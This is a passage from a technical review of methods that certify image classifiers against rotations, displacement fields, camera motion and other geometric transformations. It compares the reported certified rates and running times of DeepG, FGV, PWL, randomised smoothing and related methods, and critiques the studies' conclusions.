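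Once the sub-ranges are narrow, the other settings hardly matter. Increasing the number of cells from 250 to 25,000 brought only marginal gains, and with half-degree sub-ranges the number of samples made no difference to the certified rate. This would be expected if the pixel curves are almost straight over half a degree, since any two well-separated samples then give nearly the right line.

Super-DeepG, like FGV, cuts the range into sub-ranges of equal width, which wastes work on easy images. The reviewer who had objected to DeepG's running time suggested splitting further only when the verifier fails. Sub-ranges of 6 degrees are enough to certify 86 of the 98 correctly classified digits, at 0.13 seconds per digit with ten samples. Using 1-degree sub-ranges only for the other 12 would cut the total time from about 39 seconds to 18 and still certify all 98.

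### Lines against intervals

FGV splits the range most finely. In their first comparison of FGV with Super-DeepG, Cohen and colleagues used all 10,000 test images and the networks that Yang and colleagues had trained with CGT. They chose the width of Super-DeepG's sub-ranges so that both programs certified about the same share of images.

| Images | Largest transformation | Width, FGV | Width, Super-DeepG | Certified, FGV | Certified, Super-DeepG | Time per image, FGV | Time per image, Super-DeepG |
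|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | Rotation 30° | 0.25° | 2° | 94.2% | 94.3% | 0.002 s | 0.17 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 10° | 0.0002° | 0.0125° | 63.2% | 63.1% | 1.04 s | 0.97 s |
| TinyImageNet | Rotation 5° | 0.001° | 0.08° | 13.1% | 13.0% | 0.79 s | 1.28 s |
| TinyImageNet | Shearing 2% | 0.002% | 0.1% | 18.7% | 19.4% | 0.17 s | 0.54 s |
| TinyImageNet | Scaling 2% | 0.002% | 0.1% | 15.2% | 15.9% | 0.16 s | 0.48 s |

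Linear bounds allow sub-ranges 8 to 80 times wider, but each sub-range takes much longer to check. On MNIST, FGV needs 240 sub-ranges at about 8 microseconds each, while Super-DeepG needs 30 at about 6 milliseconds each, so FGV is 85 times faster overall. On CIFAR-10, FGV needs 100,000 sub-ranges and Super-DeepG needs 1,600, which roughly cancels out the advantage of FGV's faster checks.

The result is very different on networks without interval training. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues used the DeepG networks again. For TinyImageNet, they took a network from the 2024 verification competition that had no special training for geometric transformations. They kept narrowing FGV's sub-ranges until its certified rate stopped rising or the program ran out of memory. The table shows FGV's highest certified rate and the shortest time it took to reach it.

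| Images | Largest transformation | Accuracy | Certified, FGV | Time per image, FGV | Certified, Super-DeepG | Time per image, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | Rotation 30° | 98% | 70% | 2.81 s | 98% | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 10° | 74% | 23% | 44.40 s | 65% | 1.90 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling 1% | 79% | 24% | 2.02 s | 75% | 0.20 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Shearing 2% | 72% | 23% | 7.54 s | 69% | 0.18 s |
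| TinyImageNet | Rotation 5° | 59% | 10% | about 10 s | 18% | 3.73 s |
| TinyImageNet | Scaling 2% | 59% | 35% | 12.96 s | 36% | 4.34 s |
| TinyImageNet | Shearing 2% | 59% | 47% | 8.96 s | 48% | 3.16 s |

Super-DeepG was faster in all seven tests. It also certified far more images, except for scaling and shearing on TinyImageNet, where FGV came within one image of it.

For CIFAR-10 rotations, FGV certified 6% of the images with sub-ranges of 0.002 degrees, 19% with 0.0002 and 23% with 0.00002. Another tenfold reduction multiplied the time by ten, to 443 seconds per image, but certified no additional images.

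This plateau is puzzling because the widths of the interval bounds on both the pixels and the class scores shrink to zero as the sub-range narrows. If the network is safe over the whole range, narrow enough sub-ranges should therefore be enough to prove it. Super-DeepG had proved 65% of the images safe, so in exact arithmetic FGV should eventually certify those too.

Rounding may explain the plateau on CIFAR-10. At 0.000002 degrees, the preimage of a corner pixel moves less than a millionth of a pixel, about the smallest difference that single-precision numbers can represent at that distance from the centre. But FGV also stalled at 70% on MNIST, where the preimages in its narrowest sub-ranges still moved nearly a hundred times as far. Cohen and colleagues don't give a cause. The plateaus show that FGV is a poor choice for these networks, but they don't establish a limit on interval bounds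 in general.

The results also weaken the case that Yang and colleagues made for interval training. With linear bounds, networks trained without it reach similar or higher certified rates under rotation on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 (65% versus 63% on CIFAR-10).

On TinyImageNet, the competition network classified 59% of the images correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 18% against rotations of up to 5 degrees. The best CGT network had a similar certified rate, 17.4%, but an accuracy of only 32.2%. The comparison is rough because the competition network was tested on 100 images and the CGT network on 10,000, but a difference of almost 27 points in accuracy is too large to be due to chance. Cohen and colleagues report no attacks on the other 41 images that the competition network classified correctly, so it is unknown whether a rotation within 5 degrees would change their classification.

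### When more than one parameter varies

Most of these tests vary a single parameter. With several, the numbers of pieces multiply, as the settings that Yang and colleagues used for FGV show:

| Images | Largest transformation | Pieces per parameter | Sub-ranges | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST | Rotation 30° | 240 | 240 | 0.00045 s |
| MNIST | Translation 2 pixels in each direction | 80 × 80 | 6,400 | 0.009 s |
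| MNIST | Scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 20 × 80 × 2 × 1 | 3,200 | 0.005 s |
| MNIST | Shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 16 × 64 × 16 × 1 × 1 | 16,384 | 0.024 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 10° | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.47 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 400 × 160 | 64,000 | 0.26 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 400 × 400 × 4 × 1 | 640,000 | 2.7 s |

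The time per image rises almost exactly in proportion to the number of sub-ranges. The growth is mild only because the combined tests cover much smaller ranges. The last row, for example, allows rotations of 1 degree instead of 10. If that test covered rotations of up to 10 degrees and scaling of up to 10% without changing the sub-range widths, it would need 64 million sub-ranges and about four and a half minutes per image. Contrast and brightness add little time because small changes to them need hardly any splitting.

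A program that takes longer per sub-range reaches its limit sooner. Suppose each parameter needed as many pieces as the angle did in the MNIST rotation test, which was 60 for Super-DeepG and 10 for PWL, and suppose the time per sub-range stayed the same:

| Parameters | Sub-ranges, Super-DeepG | Time, Super-DeepG | Sub-ranges, PWL | Time, PWL |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60 | 0.4 s | 10 | 28 s |
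| 2 | 3,600 | 24 s | 100 | 4.7 min |
| 4 | 12,960,000 | 24 h | 10,000 | 7.9 h |

In this illustration, splitting the range finely is about 70 times faster than using fewer, better-bounded sub-ranges when there is one parameter, but three times slower when there are four. This is because using six times as many pieces per parameter produces 6 times as many sub-ranges for one parameter and 1,296 times as many for four. The case for fewer, better-bounded sub-ranges therefore gets stronger with each added parameter.

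The time per sub-range would also grow with more parameters. Super-DeepG's mesh has N cells along each parameter, so N^d in total for d parameters. The allowances for the parameters also add up, so each has to be smaller to keep the total within the tolerance. If every parameter contributed as much as the angle does on MNIST, the 250 cells would become 500 × 500, or 250,000, for two parameters. Four parameters would need 1,000 cells along each, or a trillion for every pixel. DeepG's search also slows down with more parameters, but it can discard large boxes without searching inside them. Super-DeepG would have to use a coarser tolerance, or narrower sub-ranges that require even more runs of the verifier.

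Batten and colleagues call the choice of where PWL should cut a range with several parameters "non-trivial", and they describe the search in detail for only one parameter. They did test one combination, rotation with shearing on CIFAR-10, by cutting each of the two ranges in half. The four sub-ranges took 205 seconds per image, or about 51 seconds each, compared with 2.8 seconds for each sub-range of the MNIST rotation.

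Cohen and colleagues report only one test with more than one parameter, the translation of MNIST digits by up to a pixel in each direction. It used 100 sub-ranges and took 1.34 seconds per digit, so each sub-range took about twice as long as in the rotation test. They report no results for combinations such as rotation with scaling, where DeepG left the most room for improvement. In one such test by Balunović and colleagues, DeepG left about two-thirds of the digits undecided.

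## Displacement fields, camera motion and separately moving objects

The displacement fields that Ruoss and colleagues certify move each pixel's preimage by its own small vector, so the image can warp like a picture on a rubber sheet. Each vector has two parameters, which makes 1,568 for an MNIST digit. Fine splitting already becomes slow with four parameters, and halving every range here would give 2¹⁵⁶⁸ pieces. The bounds therefore have to be tight enough to certify the image in a single run of the verifier.

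The basic limit is a maximum displacement δ, which in most of the tests applies to each coordinate separately. With δ = 0.5, a preimage can lie anywhere in a square extending half a pixel in each direction from its usual position.

### Independent pixels and an exact box

Intervals are loose for rotation because they let the pixels vary independently. Under a displacement field, however, the pixels of a grey image do vary independently, so each image in the box that Ruoss and colleagues calculate results from some displacement field. For colour images the box is slightly too large, because one displacement determines a pixel's red, green and blue values together.

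With an exact box, we can tell whether the network or the proof failed. Ruoss and colleagues ran two verifiers on it, DeepPoly and an exact mixed-integer program. The table shows their certified rates for two small convolutional MNIST networks. These must be shares of the correctly classified images, because some of the CIFAR-10 rates in the same study exceed the network's accuracy.

| Training | Largest displacement | DeepPoly | Mixed-integer program |
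|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DiffAI | 0.3 pixels | 90% | 91% |
| DiffAI | 0.4 pixels | 74% | 76% |
| DiffAI | 0.5 pixels | 40% | 50% |
| PGD on displaced images | 0.3 pixels | 51% | 97% |
| PGD on displaced images | 0.4 pixels | 6% | 89% |
| PGD on displaced images | 0.5 pixels | 0% | 76% |

Ruoss and colleagues report that the mixed-integer program took less than two seconds per digit on average on the DiffAI network. A single run that reached the five-minute limit would have raised the average over 100 digits to at least three seconds, so the program must have decided every case. Therefore, when displacements are limited to half a pixel, half of the digits have a displacement field that changes the network's answer. DeepPoly failed to certify only another 10% that were in fact safe.

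For the PGD network, by contrast, DeepPoly certified none of the digits at half a pixel of displacement, although at least 76% were safe. Most of those failures to certify therefore came from the proof method.

### Neighbours that move together

When every pixel moves independently, even half a pixel of movement can make an image look ragged. Ruoss and colleagues therefore add a smoothness limit γ. If τ(p) is the displacement of pixel p, then in each coordinate

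|τ(p) − τ(q)| ≤ γ for every pair of direct neighbours p and q.

A translation moves all pixels equally, so it satisfies this limit with γ = 0.

The box is no longer exact, because it ignores the smoothness limit. Linear bounds like DeepG's do not help by themselves. In DeepG they connect the pixels through a shared angle, but here each pixel's bounds depend only on its own displacement, so the connection has to come from the smoothness limits.

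Ruoss and colleagues give an example with two neighbouring pixels, x₀ and x₁, where δ is 0.5 and γ is 0.25. The margin of a small network is at least x₁ − x₀ − 0.125. The intervals are [0, 0.25] for x₀ and [0.25, 0.75] for x₁, so the margin could be as low as −0.125 and the proof fails. If v and w are the horizontal displacements of the two pixels, the linear bounds are

x₀ ≤ 0.125 + 0.25v and x₁ ≥ 0.5 + 0.5w.

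Substituting them gives a margin of at least 0.25 + 0.5w − 0.25v. If v and w vary independently between −0.5 and 0.5, the minimum is −0.125 again. But v and w can differ by at most 0.25, so the worst case is w = −0.5 and v = −0.25, where the margin is 0.0625 and the proof succeeds. In a real network, a linear program finds the worst case over all the displacements at once.

For the PGD network with displacements of up to 0.4 pixels, DeepPoly certifies 6% of the digits without a smoothness limit, 40% with γ = 0.1 and 75% with γ = 0.01. Part of the increase comes from proving a weaker claim, since a smaller γ allows fewer fields. On the DiffAI network at half a pixel, the mixed-integer program certifies 50% of the digits without a limit and 91% with γ = 0.01. So about four-fifths of the digits that the network misclassifies under some field are safe against all fields this smooth.

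At the tightest setting, γ = 0.001, the displacement field is almost a uniform shift. Opposite corners of a digit image are 54 steps apart, so their displacements differ by at most 0.054 pixels in each coordinate.

With a smoothness limit, it is also harder to know why an image was not certified. The linear bounds still include some images that no smooth field produces, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always tell whether the proof was too imprecise or the attack missed a real error.

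The largest network in the study was a CIFAR-10 residual network with 108,000 neurons. With δ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, the mixed-integer program certified 89% of the correctly classified images, taking an average of 1,168 seconds per image. The network classifies only 27.7% of the test images correctly, so the certified share is roughly a quarter of all images.

### Why rotations fit badly

A rotation is a smooth displacement field, so these certificates can in principle cover it. The displacement grows with the distance from the centre. For an MNIST digit, the preimage of a corner pixel moves by up to 0.48 pixels along an axis when the digit is turned by 2 degrees, and by up to 8.6 pixels at 30 degrees. Ruoss and colleagues tested displacements of up to 0.9 pixels. At 0.9 pixels and without a smoothness limit, the mixed-integer program certified only 5% of the digits.

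The smoothness limit has to grow as well. Subtracting the displacements of two horizontal neighbours under a rotation by θ gives

(cos θ − 1, −sin θ),

so γ must be at least sin θ, which is 0.035 for 2 degrees and 0.5 for 30. Ruoss and colleagues blame a singularity at the centre of rotation, but this difference is the same everywhere in the image.

Even for a 2-degree rotation, the proof covers far more distortions than it needs to. For example, a certificate with δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 also covers images in which the top of a digit leans left while the bottom leans right. Ruoss and colleagues recommend DeepG for those interested only in rotations. They also suggest using their intervals as input to DeepG to certify images that are warped and then rotated.

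*DeformRS* (2021), which certifies displacement fields statistically, has the same problem. It limits the square root of the sum of all squared displacements. Its certified accuracy on MNIST is 90% at a limit of 2, but shifting all 784 pixels by 2 would require a limit of 2·√784 = 56 (the paper's formula gives about 40).

### Turning the camera

Rotating or translating a picture keeps parallel lines parallel, but moving the camera generally doesn't. In a photo of a tall building taken from below, for example, the sides converge. If the scene is flat, like a traffic sign or a runway, the change between two viewpoints is described by a homography, a mapping that keeps straight lines straight but can make parallel lines converge. If the camera only turns in place, the scene doesn't have to be flat. Durand and colleagues extended PWL to homographies, assuming a camera with known lens distortion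 and a scene in which nothing blocks the view.

Yaw, a turn to the side, shows what changes. Let (X, Y) be an output pixel's position measured from the centre of the image, f the camera's focal length in pixels, and ψ the yaw angle. The preimage is then

X₀ = f · (f sin ψ + X cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − X sin ψ),

Y₀ = f · Y / (f cos ψ − X sin ψ).

The preimage under a camera turn involves a division, which a flat rotation does not. When tan ψ = f/X, the denominator reaches zero and the preimage goes to infinity. Each pixel has its own line of sight, and turning the camera adds ψ to the angle of that line. At that value of ψ, the pixel's line of sight is parallel to the original image plane and never meets it.

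This threatens the Lipschitz constant, which PWL needs to make its bounds sound. The pixel's value stays between 0 and 1, but there is no limit on how fast its preimage moves. For example, take a pixel at the right edge of an image that is 28 pixels wide, with a focal length of 43 pixels. Its critical angle is 72 degrees, and its preimage moves sideways at these speeds:

| Yaw angle | Speed of the preimage |
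|---:|---:|
| 0° | 0.83 pixels per degree |
| 5° | 0.89 pixels per degree |
| 60° | 17 pixels per degree |
| 70° | about 640 pixels per degree |

Over the first few degrees the speed hardly changes, so the slope limit stays small. Durand and colleagues found critical angles between 72 and 90 degrees for their images and tested yaw only up to 20 degrees. They also derived formulas for the angles at which the preimage can move fastest, so their program didn't have to search for them. The rest of PWL stays the same, and VENUS checks the network as before.

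### Faster bounds, and a correction

Durand and colleagues also improved PWL itself. They process pixels in parallel, cut the range before the search begins, and use two pieces for both the upper and the lower bound. The original PWL cannot handle homographies, so they compared the two programs on flat rotations:

| Images | Rotation | Time per image, PWL | Time per image, new version | Reduction in enclosed area |
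|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 5° | 87.6 s | 7.0 s | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5° | 910.3 s | 98.7 s | 1.0% |
| MNIST | 20° | 90.3 s | 36.2 s | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20° | 891.0 s | 530.9 s | 7.3% |

These times include computing the bounds but not running the verifier. The paper's headline figures are 89% less time and 7% tighter bounds, but no single test achieved both. The large savings in time came at 5 degrees, where the bounds barely improved.

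In April 2026, Durand and colleagues corrected the PWL code, which had left the slope of the bounding line out of its Lipschitz constant. If that constant is too small, the search can miss the worst violation and accept a line that isn't a valid bound, which could make the resulting certificate unreliable.

### Low rates on the benchmarks

Durand and colleagues then tested networks from the annual verification competition on 100 images per dataset, with turns of 0 to 5 degrees and shifts of 0 to 1 metre. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly over the whole range, so misclassified images appear to lower the robustness rate.

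| Camera motion | Effect on the image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Roll | Flat rotation | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch | Perspective | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw | Perspective | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward | Perspective | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways | Shearing | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical | Vertical scaling | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Durand and colleagues conclude that even networks trained with PGD can be "highly vulnerable" to camera motion, but their results don't establish this. No MNIST run timed out, so VENUS found a counterexample for every correctly classified digit it didn't certify. As with PWL, however, these counterexamples may be images that no camera motion produces. They report no search for actual yaw angles that fool the networks. Such a search would take little compute, since there is only one parameter to vary.

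Another reason for caution is that each proof covered the full 5-degree range at once. On MNIST, the certified rate for yaw was 76% for a range of 1 degree, 57% for 3 degrees, 25% for 5 degrees and zero for 10 degrees. Larger turns are harder for the network, but wider ranges also loosen the bounds. Durand and colleagues mention splitting the range as the usual remedy but report no results for it.

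For traffic signs, 178 of the 600 runs timed out, leaving those cases undecided. Durand and colleagues point out that these networks are known to be fragile even against small pixel changes. The zeros are weak evidence about traffic-sign classifiers in general, because Mohapatra and colleagues had certified a different one against much larger flat rotations by splitting the range of angles into small intervals.

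### What to put at the edge of the image

When the camera turns, part of the new view lies outside the original photograph. In the example with a focal length of 43 pixels, a yaw of 5 degrees leaves a strip about 4 pixels wide without any data. The benchmark tests fill it with black. Durand and colleagues tried other fillings on CIFAR-10:

| Yaw range | Black | Grey | Repeated edge pixels | Mirror image | Opposite edge |
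|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 to 2.5° | 34% | 33% | 42% | 42% | 35% |
| 0 to 5° | 7% | 7% | 8% | 9% | 7% |

Fillings that continue the picture smoothly raise the rate by 8 percentage points for the smaller range, so the artificial border caused some of the failures with black filling. The network can misclassify an image with such a border, but a real camera would never have taken that image. With mirroring, the rate on the traffic signs stayed at zero.

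### The runway classifier

Durand and Gariel, of the aircraft manufacturer Joby Aviation, studied a network that detects whether a runway is visible, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They trained a small residual network on images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, using random rotations, shifts and perspective changes but no training for certifiability. It classified 594 of 656 test images correctly. They chose images for verification from those 594, and certified 16% of the chosen images against camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% against turns of 1 degree.

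The first result seems too low to be explained by the network alone. From a height of 100 metres, shifting the camera by 10 centimetres moves the ground by less than 0.02 pixels in an image this small. Such a slight change seems unlikely to make the network misclassify five images out of six.

The tolerance of the Lipschitz search may matter more. In the benchmark tests it was 0.01, so each bound could be up to 0.01 looser than necessary. If the runway study used the same value, the tolerance could have exceeded the effect of the shift at that height. A network without robustness training may well be impossible to certify when the bounds on every pixel are that loose.

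### One transformation for each object

A homography applies one transformation to the whole image. In many scenes, the background stays still while several objects move differently, and neither a homography nor NNLander-VeriF can represent this. Estornell and colleagues give each object its own transformation. They study networks that control a simulated machine from camera images, so they must also track what happens after the network chooses an action.

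One of their machines is Acrobot, an arm with two links and a joint between them. The first link rotates about a fixed point. The second rotates about the end of the first, so its picture turns by its own angle and also shifts with the first link. For each link they store a picture and a transparency mask, which is 1 where the link covers a pixel and 0 elsewhere. With Y₀ for the background, Y₁ and Y₂ for the transformed pictures and α₁ and α₂ for the transformed masks, the value of a pixel is

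Y₀(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + α₁Y₁(1 − α₂) + α₂Y₂.

The second link is in front, so it hides the first wherever α₂ is 1.

DeepG supplies linear bounds on each picture and each mask. A modified version of CROWN then bounds the products in the formula. Bounding operations one at a time can be loose, but Estornell and colleagues compared the bounds before and after blending and found no significant loss of tightness. DeepG has already handled the sines, cosines and interpolation, so only a few products remain.

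### From one image to the next state

A controller's action changes the machine's position, which changes the next image. The method follows this loop for a whole range of starting states, such as a first-link angle between 45 and 50 degrees:

1. Bound the image for every state in the range.
2. Bound the actions that the controller could choose for those images.
3. Apply the equations of motion to obtain a box that contains every possible next state.
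4. Repeat from that box.

The result is a sequence of reachable sets. If none of them contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for that many steps. The overestimate grows over time because each step starts from a box that is already too large.

Estornell and colleagues tested controllers with six fully connected layers on Acrobot and two other standard tasks, Pendulum (a single swinging arm) and CartPole (a cart that balances a pole). With colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, the reachable sets remained informative for several steps on all three tasks. According to the paper, earlier methods could not produce such sets for CartPole or Acrobot under geometric transformations, even for one step. The boxes widened most for Acrobot's second link, whose movement varies more than the first link's.

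Bounding the image for one step took 4.3 seconds for Pendulum, 17.3 for CartPole and 26.2 for Acrobot. For images of 10 by 10 pixels it took between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds, so a hundred times as many pixels increased the time by a factor of 7 to 36.

To measure looseness, they simulated many starting states and calculated the distance from each bound to the nearest simulated state. This can only overstate the looseness, because the simulations may have missed the most extreme states. The gap grew with every step and was generally larger for larger images, especially on Acrobot. Each image size had its own controller, so the gap may have been larger because larger images are harder to bound or because their controllers behaved more erratically.

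These experiments define no unsafe states, so they do not test whether any controller is safe. Even if they defined some, a box that included unsafe states would not show whether the controller was safe, because the machine might be unable to reach the unsafe states in the box.

### Telling real failures from loose bounds

Two later methods for camera-based controllers make this distinction explicitly. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, divide the starting states into cells and classify the undecided cells as "mixed" or "loose". A mixed cell contains both safe and unsafe starting states, so no proof can cover the whole cell, and they split it along the estimated boundary between the two. A loose cell has the same true answer throughout, but the bounds are too wide to prove it, so they split it along the variable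 that most affects the controller's actions. On CartPole, this left 8.2% of starting states undecided, compared with 21.9% when every variable was halved, within the same computing time.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) first look for real failures by simulating many starting states in each cell of the state space, and attempt a proof only if none of them fails. Every cell ends up falsified, verified or unresolved. On an emergency braking task with grey images, they resolved all the cells, whereas an earlier verifier had left 38% of the state space unresolved. With colour images, they resolved more than 80% of the cells.

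Both methods replace the camera with a neural network trained to generate images of the scene, so they can handle scenes too complicated to be divided into flat moving objects. Their proofs and the failures they find apply to the images this network generates. Estornell and colleagues avoid the learned model by calculating the images from geometry, but they need a scene that can be divided into such objects and a known model of how the machine moves.

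## What a certificate for one image leaves open, and other guarantees for large networks

Deterministic proofs of rotation robustness for a single image start from the untransformed original. This works for a test set, where the original is available, but a deployed system receives only an image that someone may already have rotated by an unknown angle. Running DeepG or Super-DeepG on the received image can prove that further rotations won't change the answer. Fischer and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that such a proof doesn't show that the original would have received the same answer.

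Independent pixel changes don't cause this problem. If the received image differs from the original by at most ε in every pixel, the ball of radius ε around the received image contains the original, so a proof for the ball covers both. The same argument fails for rotation because interpolation prevents a rotation of −10 degrees from exactly undoing a rotation of 10 degrees.

### Rotating back does not restore the image

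Let T_β(x) be the image x after a rotation by the angle β with bilinear interpolation. The composition error is the difference between turning the image twice and turning it once by the total angle:

ε(β, γ) = T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_{β+γ}(x).

With β = −γ, this is the difference between the image after a turn there and back and the original.

A shift by half a pixel shows where the error comes from. Shifting a row with the values 0, 1, 0, 0 to the right by half a pixel averages each pixel with its left neighbour, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Shifting it back averages each pixel with its right neighbour, which gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0. The error is (0.25, −0.5, 0.25, 0), with a Euclidean length of 0.61.

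No other shift of the received row would recover the original. Bilinear interpolation takes weighted averages, so every shifted version of the received row has values of at most 0.5, while the original contains a 1. A proof for all shifts of the received row therefore doesn't cover the original.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) note in *TSS* that rotating an image twice by 15 degrees gives a result very similar, but not identical, to rotating it once by 30 degrees. Shifts by whole pixels do add up exactly, except at the border.

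Interpolation also makes it unreliable to study rotation and translation separately and add up their effects. Suppose a white pixel sits between two black ones, so its value falls to 1 − |u| when the preimage moves sideways by u pixels. If a rotation moves the preimage 0.2 pixels to the right and a translation moves it 0.2 pixels to the left, each alone lowers the value by 0.2. Adding these effects gives a drop of 0.4, but when both are applied the movements cancel and the pixel stays white. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, prove that this kind of error can shrink only in proportion to the transformation, so it matters even for tiny transformations.

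They also tried to predict which of 16,384 transformations would change a photograph classifier's answer. Adding separate effects gave the wrong prediction in 11.97% of cases, and using a formula for the joint effect did so in 10.23%. They don't claim to certify anything, but the result is a reason to be cautious about combining separate estimates for rotation and translation.

### A vote among rotated copies

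Fischer and colleagues adapted randomised smoothing, a technique for pixel noise, to rotations and translations. For rotations, their method draws many random angles from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, rotates the image by each angle, runs the network on every copy and returns the most frequent answer.

If rotations composed exactly, turning the input by γ would add γ to every angle in the vote. The bell curve of angles would keep its shape and move sideways by γ, and a small move can't change many votes. In the worst case, the network is right at every angle below some threshold and wrong at every angle above it. Let p_A be the probability that a random copy gets the winning class, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The threshold then lies at σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and the winning class keeps its majority until the curve has moved that far. With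 p_B as an upper limit on the runner-up's probability, the general formula for the safe angle is

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For σ = 30 degrees, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of 38 degrees, while 0.6 and 0.4 give less than 8.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the method estimates a lower limit for it from the sample. Even if a sample has 200 copies and all get the same answer, the lower limit at 99% confidence is only 0.977, which caps the radius at about 2σ. When the sample is too small to decide, the classifier abstains.

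The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works on networks far too large for DeepPoly or VENUS. But the certificate covers only the vote, so it guarantees nothing about the original network used alone. The certificate also holds only with high probability, because an unlucky sample can lead to an overestimate of p_A. Batten and colleagues distinguish smoothing from their own work for this reason, and Durand and colleagues likewise call the guarantees of statistical methods weaker than those of formal verification.

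### Three ways to handle the composition error

The radius formula assumes that rotations compose, but interpolated rotations don't. Fischer and colleagues offer three methods, which differ in how they handle this.

BaseSPT ignores the error, so it gives no valid certificate, but it can still help in practice. On CIFAR-10, the worst of 100 random rotations of up to 30 degrees cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 91% to 26%, while BaseSPT's vote classified 85% of the same rotated images correctly. These rotations seem to have been chosen to fool the ordinary network, so the test may understate how much rotations can reduce the vote's accuracy.

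DistSPT makes each voter tolerant of small pixel changes by classifying every rotated copy with a second, inner vote among versions of that copy with random pixel noise. The same formula, with noise in place of angles, gives a Euclidean distance within which the inner vote can't change. Let E be an upper limit on the length of the composition error. If the inner vote can't change within a distance of E, it gives the same answer for the twice-rotated image as for the once-rotated one, so the formula for angles applies again.

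To find E, Fischer and colleagues measured the error on training images, using interval arithmetic to cover all attack angles up to 30 degrees and random samples for the angles in the vote. They blurred the images and masked their outer edges to keep the error small, then set E to roughly 1.5 times the largest error they measured. A further test showed, with 99.9% confidence, that E is large enough for at least 99% of images from the same source. The guarantee is therefore distributional, meaning it holds for most images but not necessarily for a particular one.

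The table shows the results for rotation. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset with ten classes. The certified rates are shares of all 1,000 test images.

| Images | E | Accuracy of the network | Certified | Radius, lower quartile | Radius, median | Time per image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 0.55 | 99% | 97% | 38° | 45° | 2.6 s |
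| CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 72% | 56% | 7° | 25° | 96 s |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.20 | 84% | 73% | 12° | 30° | 86 s |
| ImageNet | 1.20 | 32% | 23% | 2° | 16° | 86 s |

Only 37 to 55% of all Restricted ImageNet images are certified for the full 30 degrees of rotation, although Fischer and colleagues present their 73% as robustness to rotations of up to 30 degrees. The 73% includes images certified only for smaller rotations. A quarter of the certified images have radii of about 12 degrees or less, and between half and three-quarters reach 30 degrees. These quartiles must refer to the certified images alone, since the 27% of images that failed would otherwise have made the lower quartile zero.

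The limit E is weak here too, because covering every attack angle took too much computation for large photographs. Fischer and colleagues instead used the largest error over ten random angles. They acknowledge that the ImageNet certificate therefore formally holds only against random rotations, so it doesn't cover an attacker who looks for the worst angle. They reused the same limit for Restricted ImageNet.

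The inner vote also multiplies the computation. Each photograph from Restricted ImageNet needs 50 rotated copies and 2,000 noisy versions of each copy, so the network must run 100,000 times.

### Working back to the unknown original

IndivSPT, the third method, works from the received picture and a range that contains the angle, without access to the original or the exact angle. It computes an interval for every pixel of the original, then bounds the composition error for all originals within those intervals.

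For example, if the angle lies between 23 and 26 degrees, the preimage of the pixel (5, 1) from the earlier examples lies in the box [4.06, 4.21] × [2.85, 3.11]. Suppose the value of (5, 1) in the received image is about 0.9. At the corner of the box furthest from the original pixel (3, 3), that pixel has a weight of about 0.37, and the other three pixels would contribute only 0.63 even if they were all white. The pixel (3, 3) must contribute the missing 0.27, so its value is at least 0.27/0.37, or 0.73. The upper limit stays at 1.

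Other received pixels give further limits on (3, 3), and the method keeps only the values that satisfy all of them. It then repeats the calculation with the new intervals instead of assuming that the neighbours could have any value. Some sub-ranges of angles leave a pixel with no possible value, so the method can rule them out.

Fischer and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits attacked with rotations of up to 10 degrees. The vote classified 98% of the attacked digits correctly. For 76% of those, they could certify that the original had the same class, which took about 46 seconds per digit. For shifts of up to one pixel, the vote classified 71% correctly, and they certified 88% of those. The main experiments cover only digits, because interval arithmetic loses too much precision when used to reconstruct the original.

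### Small balls along the curve of rotated images

Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is equivalent to applying it once with other parameters. Gaussian blur and changes of brightness and contrast are resolvable, and for these a vote over the parameters works without correction for interpolation.

Rotation and scaling fail the test, so TSS certifies them with pixel noise alone. For rotation, it rotates the clean image by many angles in the range and takes a vote of the classifier's predictions on noisy versions of each copy. The result of each vote can't change within a Euclidean ball around that copy. If the balls together contain the rotated image for every angle in between, the whole range is certified.

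Many small balls placed along the curve of rotated images fit it much more closely than a single large ball does. For the thin stroke with values 0, 1, 0, two shifts that differ by t pixels give images √2·t apart. Balls with a radius of 0.1 therefore cover the curve if the shifts at their centres are at most 0.14 pixels apart. For real images, TSS uses a Lipschitz constant to bound the distance between neighbouring copies, much as DeepG does for its lines, so the coverage of the angles is rigorous and only the votes are statistical.

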